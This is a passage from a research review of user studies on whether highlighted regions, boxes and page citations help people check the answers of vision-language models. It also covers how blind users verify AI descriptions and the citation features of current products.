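| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |
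| Correct judgments when the answer was right | 78.8% | 84.5% |
| Correct judgments when the answer was wrong | 72.2% | 54.8% |

With highlights, people took about a quarter less time but recognized far fewer of the wrong answers. Scores varied a lot from person to person, but the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two groups were about equal in size, it is roughly 2.6 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). People also recognized more of the right answers, but that gain is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

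Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 100 of them are wrong. At these rates, people with highlights would judge 815 answers correctly, compared with 782 without. But they would let 45 errors through instead of 28. An experiment that reported only overall accuracy would count this as a success. (Below about 75 percent right answers, overall accuracy would fall as well.)

The highlights probably had this effect because they mark the facts that went into the answer, while many errors are in what the model did with those facts. A reader can confirm that every colored phrase matches the question and still miss an arithmetic mistake. Similarly, in the receipt example, the box marks the correct total, but the model misread the number.

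### Physicians and marked X-rays

A 2022 experiment with 220 physicians in the United States used boxes on images. Of these physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays. They first looked at the X-ray with a short note about the patient and then saw a diagnosis from an AI assistant, which they could accept, change or reject. The assistant was simulated, and the researchers made its advice correct in six cases and incorrect in two.

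Some of the physicians saw a box around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. Expert radiologists had prepared both kinds of explanation by hand.

| | With a box | With a comparison X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses after correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses after incorrect advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
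| Time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time on incorrect advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Physicians did clearly better with a box than with a comparison image when the advice was correct. When it was incorrect, the difference was small and could be due to chance, and which group did better varied from case to case. For a normal X-ray on which the assistant reported pneumonia, 6 of 28 physicians with a box gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 11 of 28 with a comparison image. When the assistant mistook a broken rib for a nodule, 6 of 27 with a box were correct, compared with 2 of 31 with a comparison image.

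When given incorrect advice, physicians made the wrong diagnosis about three quarters of the time, even though they had examined the X-ray before seeing the advice. Some of these diagnoses would have been wrong anyway, but how many is unknown because no group worked without advice.

The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the assistant. Boxes increased quick agreement with both correct and incorrect advice, which the researchers interpret as physicians relying on the advice without verifying it. I think speed is ambiguous evidence for this, because a box should also make careful checking faster. The results for incorrect advice are more troubling, since physicians with a box spent less time on it and were no better at catching the mistake.

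When the advice was correct, boxes helped radiologists only if the assistant's stated confidence was low, and other physicians only if it was high. But the researchers had drawn tighter boxes for high-confidence advice, so it isn't clear whether the stated confidence or the tightness of the boxes caused the difference.

Every physician in this experiment saw some kind of explanation, so it compares boxes with another explanation, not with advice alone. An earlier experiment compared marked X-rays with unmarked ones and found that the markings helped when the advice was correct. Neither result settles how boxes compare with advice alone when the advice is wrong, which is the more important comparison for safety.

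### Evidence highlighted on the page

*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to region citation. PageGuide is a browser extension that answers questions about web pages with numbered references. When the user clicks a reference, the page scrolls to the highlighted evidence. If the evidence is in a map, chart or photograph, the extension can draw a box or an arrow on the image.

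The team showed 92 students responses from Gemini models and asked whether each was correct. About half were wrong. Each student completed eight tasks of up to three minutes, four of them with the highlights turned off. Four tasks involved an answer about one long page. In the other four, students reviewed the steps of an AI agent that had worked through several pages, for example to find an item and put it in a shopping cart.

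| Correct judgments | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 65% | 77% |
| Right responses | 71% | 86% |
| Wrong responses | 60% | 70% |
| Evidence in text | 67% | 81% |
| Evidence in images, maps or charts | 63% | 74% |
| Answer about one page | 53% | 62% |
| Steps across several pages | 76% | 88% |

People got better at recognizing both right and wrong responses when they were shown highlights. They also scrolled less and selected less text on the single-page tasks, so the highlights reduced how much searching they had to do.

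The tasks with several pages are a less reliable test, because the version without highlights may also have left out the evidence that the highlights point to. The questionnaire at the end of the experiment describes that version as having no screenshots of the steps, and one participant complained of being unable to see the information on the page.

On the single-page tasks, where everyone could see the page, accuracy rose by 9 points, from slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. With 184 judgments in each condition, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so these tasks alone don't firmly establish a benefit. The tasks were also hard, because a typical page had about 10,000 words and each answer depended on two separate pieces of evidence.

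The time saved is small and somewhat uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues report that highlights cut the overall time from 73 to 67 seconds, but their separate figures for the two kinds of task average to about 79 seconds without highlights and 75 with them. Highlights saved time when the response was right (71 seconds instead of 82) but not when it was wrong (77 instead of 76), so people didn't rush through the wrong answers as they had with the HoT highlights. Highlights also saved 9 seconds when the evidence was visual and none when it was text.

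### Why the results differ

Accuracy on right and wrong answers can be hard to compare across experiments, because someone who accepts everything scores 100 percent on the right ones. One remedy is to subtract the percentage of wrong answers people accept from the percentage of right answers they accept. The result is 0 for someone who accepts everything or guesses at random, and 100 for a perfect judge.

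| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoT, without highlights | 78.8% | 27.8% | 51.0 |
| HoT, with highlights | 84.5% | 45.2% | 39.3 |
| PageGuide, highlights off | 71% | 40% | 31 |
| PageGuide, highlights on | 86% | 30% | 56 |

HoT highlights made people worse at judging answers, while PageGuide highlights made them better at it. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, people followed both correct and wrong advice more often with the richest interface than with the plainest, so the difference between the two rates barely changed, from 11.6 with the plainest to 12.8 with the richest.

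The length of the source may explain much of the contrast between HoT and PageGuide. An arithmetic question is short enough to read in full, and people without highlights took the time to do so. Highlights seem to have made the others read less carefully. A 10,000-word page is too long to read in three minutes, so a highlight there shows people evidence they might never have found.

The two kinds of highlight also allow different checks. PageGuide highlights the part of the page where the reader can check the answer. HoT highlights the facts that the answer repeats from the question, and these can all be correct even when the answer is wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it lets a person verify the answer. But the experiments also used different questions, models and time limits, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

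### Do people notice a wrong region?

Neither experiment separates the effects of right and wrong highlights. On the PageGuide tasks, the evidence that Gemini 3 Flash identified matched the annotators' evidence only moderately, with F1 scores of 0.65 for single pages and 0.49 for several pages, so some of the highlights participants saw were probably wrong or incomplete. These may have misled people, or they may have helped people spot wrong answers by pointing to something irrelevant.

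A small study suggests that people notice when a region is wrong, at least when they are looking for it. In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Visual Reasoning*, Sarch, Saha and colleagues (2025) trained a model to attach a point in the image to each step of its reasoning. They marked each point with a blue circle and asked twenty participants whether the circle was on what the accompanying reasoning sentence described. Participants said yes in 72.8 percent of cases.

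Participants also rated from 1 to 5 how much the circle helped them understand the sentence. The average was 3.81 when the circle was in the right place and 2.26 when it wasn't. Only ten people gave these ratings, and the test for placement was lenient, since a circle counted as right if it touched any part of the described region.

These ratings are about understanding a sentence, not checking an answer. Participants had also just judged whether the circle was in the right place, so they were unlikely to overlook a mistake. A user who wants to know what a contract says isn't prompted to check the location first. The sentences also named the object, which makes a misplaced circle much easier to spot than a box around the wrong one of two similar price tables.

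### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested whether showing a region helps people judge a current vision-language model's answers, while also varying whether the region is right. *PageGuide* comes closest. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) has a related design. People judged a vision-language model's answer alone, then with a written explanation, and then with scores for the explanation's quality. Their accuracy rose at each stage, but the stages always came in the same order, so people also had more time to think. The explanations marked no regions.

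The missing experiment would show people right and wrong answers, each with the right region, a wrong region or no region. For example, a user might ask for the total on a receipt that lists a subtotal of $63.50 and a total of $68.50.

| | Box around the total | Box around the subtotal | No box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers "$68.50" | The reader can confirm the answer | The reader may reject a right answer | The reader has to find the total |
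| The model answers "$63.50" | The reader can see the mistake | The box seems to confirm a wrong answer | The reader has to find the total |

A box around the subtotal is most misleading when the model wrongly gives the subtotal as its answer, because the number in the box matches the answer. To catch the error, a reader has to notice the word "subtotal". The experiment should use wrong regions of this kind, taken from mistakes that models really make, because random regions would be too easy to dismiss.

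For each of the six combinations, researchers would record how often people accept the answer and how long they take. The share of wrong answers that people reject measures how often they catch errors, and the share of right answers they reject is the false alarm rate. Researchers would also need to report time separately for right and wrong answers, because a region may save time on wrong answers by discouraging people from checking.

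With these results, a developer could estimate whether a particular system's regions would help. Suppose people catch 60 percent of wrong answers without a region, 80 percent with a right region and 40 percent with a wrong one. If r is the share of wrong answers that come with a right region, then

errors caught with regions = 80 × r + 40 × (1 − r)

This exceeds 60 only if r is more than one half. Developers can't get r from strict attributed accuracy, because that metric counts every wrong answer as a failure. They would have to measure how well their systems point when the answer is wrong, which benchmarks rarely report separately.

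Such an experiment would not have to be very large. Researchers would need about 350 judgments in each combination, or 2,100 in total, to detect a rise from 60 to 70 percent in the share of errors caught, using the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. If each person judges 12 answers, that takes about 180 people. Somewhat more would be needed in practice, because judgments by the same person tend to resemble each other.

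About half of the answers were wrong in both the HoT and PageGuide experiments, and people who keep finding mistakes stay alert. Someone who uses a good model at work may see only one mistake in twenty answers. Researchers could give some participants mostly correct answers and test whether they still read what is in the box when an error appears.

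## What a person needs from a region in order to check an answer

To check a statement in an answer, a reader looks at the marked region, works out what it shows, and decides whether the statement follows. The reader also needs some assurance that nothing elsewhere in the image would change that judgment. A region can be inadequate for any part of this check.

### Requirements

The region has to contain enough for the user to tell whether the answer is right. In *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 blind people about the apps that describe the world to them. One had a work document with the date "10/01", and the app said the paperwork was due on October 1st, but the date was January 10. A sighted reader couldn't tell which date was meant from a box around "10/01" alone. Another date on the same document, such as 25/01, would show that the day comes first,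 so the system should mark that one too.

The region should also include anything that would overturn the answer. A clause that sets a late-payment penalty of 2 percent may continue on the next page with an exception for public bodies. Readers who are shown only the penalty are unlikely to notice that the exception is missing. A system can help by searching for exceptions, footnotes and later amendments, and marking any it finds.

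The reader must be able to interpret the region, which often depends on its surroundings. One participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study photographed a class schedule, but the app lost the table's structure, so the participant had to guess which professor taught which class. Another wanted the recipe on a brownie box and heard it mixed with the nutrition facts. A bounding box around a single table cell creates the same problem for a sighted reader, since "412" means little without its row and column headings. If the headings are two pages back, the system has to repeat them beside the cell.

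Each region should belong to one claim. "Two girls are handing out literature and balloons", a test sentence from *Atomic Visual Entailment* (October 2026), contains two claims, and a reader who sees a box around the balloons may accept both. The paper's system splits statements into single facts. About 36 percent of the statements in its test set contained more than one fact.

But splitting a statement into separate facts can go too far. When models judged every fact in isolation and a fixed rule combined the verdicts, this method corrected 468 of the mistakes they made on whole statements but introduced 644 new ones. Readers could make a similar mistake. Suppose the claim is that a boy in a red hat is kicking a ball. If one box shows a boy in a red hat and another shows a different boy kicking a ball, both boxes are right but the claim is false. The reader therefore needs to see the whole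 sentence next to the boxes.

Finally, inspecting the region has to take less effort than searching the image from scratch. This can conflict with the other requirements, because a region that includes every heading, exception and neighboring line may fill most of the page. A system can mark the decisive words strongly and the context lightly, so that readers know where to start and can still see the rest.

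### One question and four regions

Suppose a user asks how many people a company's Leeds office employed in 2025, and the model answers "412". The evidence is a table 600 pixels wide and 300 high, with ten rows of equal height. The top row lists the years, and each of the nine rows below it covers one office, with Leeds second. According to a note just below the table, the 2025 figure for Leeds includes 60 agency workers, whom the company doesn't employ, so the correct answer is 352.

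The page measures 800 by 1,100 pixels, and the benchmark's reference box surrounds the table. A region passes if its intersection over union (IoU) with that box is at least 0.5. The system shows the user only the cropped region.

| Region | IoU | Overlap test | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine office rows, without the years | 0.90 | Passes | Can't tell which column is 2025 |
| The whole table | 1.00 | Passes | Confirms the wrong answer |
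| The top three rows, and the note in a second box | 0.30 and 0 | Fails | Sees that the answer should be 352 |
| The whole page | 0.20 | Fails | Can find the mistake, but has to search for it |

The region with a perfect score is the most harmful. A judge model that rates whether the boxed content supports the answer, as in CiteVQA, would probably accept the whole table too, because the note is outside the box. To test for this failure, a benchmark needs to label evidence that would change the answer as well as evidence that supports it.

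### Answers without a single region

When the model answers that something is absent, the system can show where it looked. If a tenant asks whether a 30-page lease restricts pets and the model finds nothing, the system could list the pages it searched, the two it couldn't read, and the closest passages it found. The tenant would then know to read those two pages and to check the closest passages, since a clause about "animals" may be the answer. In a photograph, the system could mark the parts it can't judge, such as the wall behind an open door. A list of searched pages doesn't prove that the model read them properly, but the reader can check text independently with a word search.

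An image can support a claim, contradict it or leave it undecided. The system in *Atomic Visual Entailment* has two small models judge each claim in several ways, and a simple classifier combines the twelve verdicts into one. The system draws boxes only for supported or contradicted claims, by taking a phrase from a model's written reasoning and using a detector to box the matching object.

To leave out the box, the system has to recognize that a claim is undecided, and it did so for only 68 percent of undecided claims. It wrongly judged the rest to be supported or contradicted, and it normally shows a box for such claims. Contradictions were also somewhat harder to point to than support. The extracted phrase matched something annotators had labeled in the picture for 77 percent of contradicted claims and 87 percent of supported ones, partly because the evidence against a claim is often that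 an object is missing.

For a count, the system can number every item it counted so the reader can spot duplicates and omissions. Checking every item becomes tedious when the count is large. If a model counts 200 seats in a photograph of a hall, it could divide the picture into 20 squares and give a subtotal for each. If three subtotals are wrong, a reader who recounts four squares chosen at random has about a 51 percent chance of finding at least one error.

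To check an answer that compares two values, the reader needs the region for each. If revenue for 2024 is on page 8 and revenue for 2025 is on page 31, the reader should see both figures side by side, with their headings and units. If page 31 also corrects the 2024 figure, the reader should see that correction too, since it could reverse the answer.

Judgments of a whole scene are harder still. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) gives the example of an outfit. Asked "Do they match?", Gemini answered that the clothes didn't really match. Asked whether they went well together, it called them "a fairly standard casual combination". A box around the clothes would fit either answer. It would be more useful to tell the user that this is a judgment of the whole picture, and to mark the details that count for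 and against it.

If no region supports the answer, the system should report that and give the reason, because a missing box could also mean that the search failed or that the model left the box out by mistake. On VISTAQA, one system returned so many empty masks that users could have learned little from them.

### Users who can't check by looking

A region can still help people with low vision. Chen and colleagues, who built the VizWiz answer-grounding data, suggest that an app could magnify it. In one of their examples, ten people answered a question about a packet of pasta, and the most common answer was "pasta". If the app enlarged the label, the user could read the flavor, "Creamy Tomato Basil Penne".

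They also suggest hiding everything outside the region, because roughly 12 percent of pictures taken for such apps contain private information, which a blind photographer can't check for. Hiding the rest of the picture protects users when somebody else sees it, but removes surroundings that a sighted helper might need to catch a mistake.

Neither idea lets a person without sight check an answer. Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* that heatmaps and boxes exclude the people who depend most on AI descriptions. Both interview studies describe other ways blind people check answers. Some of Alharbi and colleagues' participants test an app on things they already know, shake a can to hear what is inside, or ask a sighted person. When an app described one package as possibly an ice pop, its owner could feel that it was corn on the cob.

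Sakib and colleagues interviewed six people. One scans a can's barcode and compares the result with the AI's description. Another takes three or four photographs from different angles and believes the answer if it stays the same. The barcode is stronger evidence, because one model can make the same mistake in every photograph. Some participants blamed their own photography when an answer was wrong, which makes it harder for them to learn when the model is unreliable.

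These checks take effort, and many people reserve them for important questions. In *Say It My Way* (2026), blind participants wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm medication labels and medical reports. In *Lost in Instructions* (2026), only two participants deliberately photographed the same page of a product manual with several apps and waited for the results to agree before acting. *More Than Just Access* (2026) notes that people often turn to AI when they have no other way to check.

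Chen, Iyer and Pavel automated the comparison between apps. Their system can collect three descriptions from each of three models and summarize where the nine descriptions agree and disagree. In a test, 15 blind and low-vision people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with this approach as with a single description. They also rated the descriptions as less reliable overall, so part of the gain could come from general distrust. Disagreement is a useful warning, but models can also give the same wrong answer.

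*Believing without Seeing* instead gives the user a two-part score for the model's written explanation. Suppose a model is asked what time of day a photograph was taken and answers "noon", when it was taken in the afternoon. Its explanation mentions the shadows and a clock on a building, but not the time on the clock.

- Visual fidelity is the share of details in the explanation that a second model confirms from the picture. Here it is 0.50.
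- Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. It is the probability that the explanation implies the given answer, divided by the sum of these probabilities for all the options. With 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon, 0.01 for morning and almost nothing for dawn, it comes to 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57.

The user sees the product, about 0.29, and has good reason to doubt the answer. On one set of general questions, people who saw this product judged answers more accurately than those who saw only the explanation, by 11.1 percentage points, and their over-reliance was 15.4 points lower.

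The participants were recruited online and weren't shown the pictures, so blind users may respond differently. On questions that blind people had asked, the product didn't reliably separate right from wrong answers for two of the three models, which the researchers attribute mainly to overly strict reference answers. A second model does the checking, so the user is still trusting an AI.

A region that people can touch comes closer to what a box does for sighted readers. In *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026) put a map of a neighborhood on a laptop's trackpad. A hum grows louder as the user's finger nears a place, and when the finger is inside it, the trackpad vibrates and the computer speaks the place's name. The user can also ask an AI agent questions. Eight of the 14 blind and low-vision participants checked the agent's spoken answers by moving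 a finger across the map. One, told that a market was to the east, moved east until the computer announced it.

This check can expose the agent's mistakes, though not the map's, because the names under the finger come from map data and not from the agent. But one participant swept over a place the agent had described correctly, didn't notice it, and afterwards couldn't tell whether the AI was at fault.

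Exploring a photograph by touch may help blind users check an answer, even though an AI would have to supply the labels for what they touch. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) describes earlier work with a system called ImageExplorer, in which blind participants became more skeptical of AI errors when they explored images by touch than when they relied on captions.

For documents, the prototype in *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) names the page objects behind each answer. Its developers leave open whether a blind reader can practically check an answer by opening an object's raw data record or going back to the PDF.

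### A clerk and a radiologist

Sighted users also differ in what they need from a region. A clerk who audits invoices has to check exact figures. If a model reports a line total of $564, a region showing the quantity (12), the unit price ($45.50) and the printed total lets the clerk multiply and get $546. If the printed total is also $546, the model swapped two digits, and if it is $564, the supplier made the mistake. The clerk may do this hundreds of times a day, so the region should be small and always laid out the same way. To check that $45.50 is the agreed price, the clerk needs a second region from the purchase order.

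To decide what a shadow is, a radiologist may need to compare it with the other lung and with earlier scans, so a crop would remove much of the evidence. An outline on the full-size image is better, preferably one they can switch off, since the line can hide a faint edge. They still have to search the whole image for anything the model missed. The region gives them a second opinion about one place, and they may judge that opinion more independently if they read the scan first.

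### What products return

Anthropic and Google both offer developers tools that cite documents, and their documented citations point to text, files and pages. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, software splits a PDF's text into sentences, and Claude's answer can list cited sentences for each claim, with page numbers. The citations don't include boxes marking image regions, because "image citations are not yet possible", and a scan without extractable text can't be cited at all. But Anthropic's guide to PDFs explains that Claude also receives every page as an image, so it can answer from a chart it can't cite.

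Anthropic describes the citations as the exact passages "that support each claim", but the page describes no step that tests whether they do. Anthropic recommends that developers who extract fields from documents check that each field has a value and a citation, because the system guarantees neither. The quotes should be genuine, since software derives them from the locations that the model cites. This avoids invented quotes being matched to a plausible region, although a genuine quote can still fail to support the claim.

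A sentence is a poor unit for citing a table. Developers can supply their own blocks of text, which Claude cites whole. If each block contains a table row and its column headings, the reader sees both.

Google's File Search tool finds relevant passages in a developer's files and attaches the file name and source to the answer. *Gemini API File Search is now multimodal*, by Solovyev and Dwivedi, announced page citations and search over images as well as text.

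In a long document, a page number saves most of the search time. In the earlier 40-page example, a correct page number saves 780 of the 800 seconds a full search takes, and a box saves only another 10. Boxes help more on crowded pages, on large scans, and on pages with two similar tables, where the reader might check the wrong one. Developers who want boxes can ask a model to write coordinates, as CiteVQA did, but they have to check the boxes themselves.

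### When the source is a video

When an answer cites a whole video, the user faces a long search for the part that supports it. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) examined 11,943 claims from Gemini 2.5 Pro, each citing a YouTube video. Three other models judged whether the video's transcript, title, description and upload date supported the claim. The judges found no support for 3.7 to 18.7 percent of claims, depending on the judge and the subject.

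Few of these claims contradicted the video. Most added a precise detail that the judges couldn't find, or overstated what the video established. Such errors take a long time to catch, because a viewer who hasn't heard a claimed percentage after ten minutes can't rule out that it comes later.

Some of the claims were supported only by what was visible on screen. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello took about 1,000 claims, half of which had failed the test on text, and gave one judge the video as well. The share it accepted rose from 50 to 62.6 percent, a net gain equal to about a quarter of the claims that had failed. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, may have been lenient because it is from the same family as the audited model. To check a claim that rests on an on-screen graphic, the user needs a time stamp and a still frame with the graphic marked, because a quote from the transcript can't confirm it.

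Most of the failed claims still had no support when the judge could see the video. No frame would help with those, so the system should drop the unsupported detail or tell the user that it didn't come from the video.
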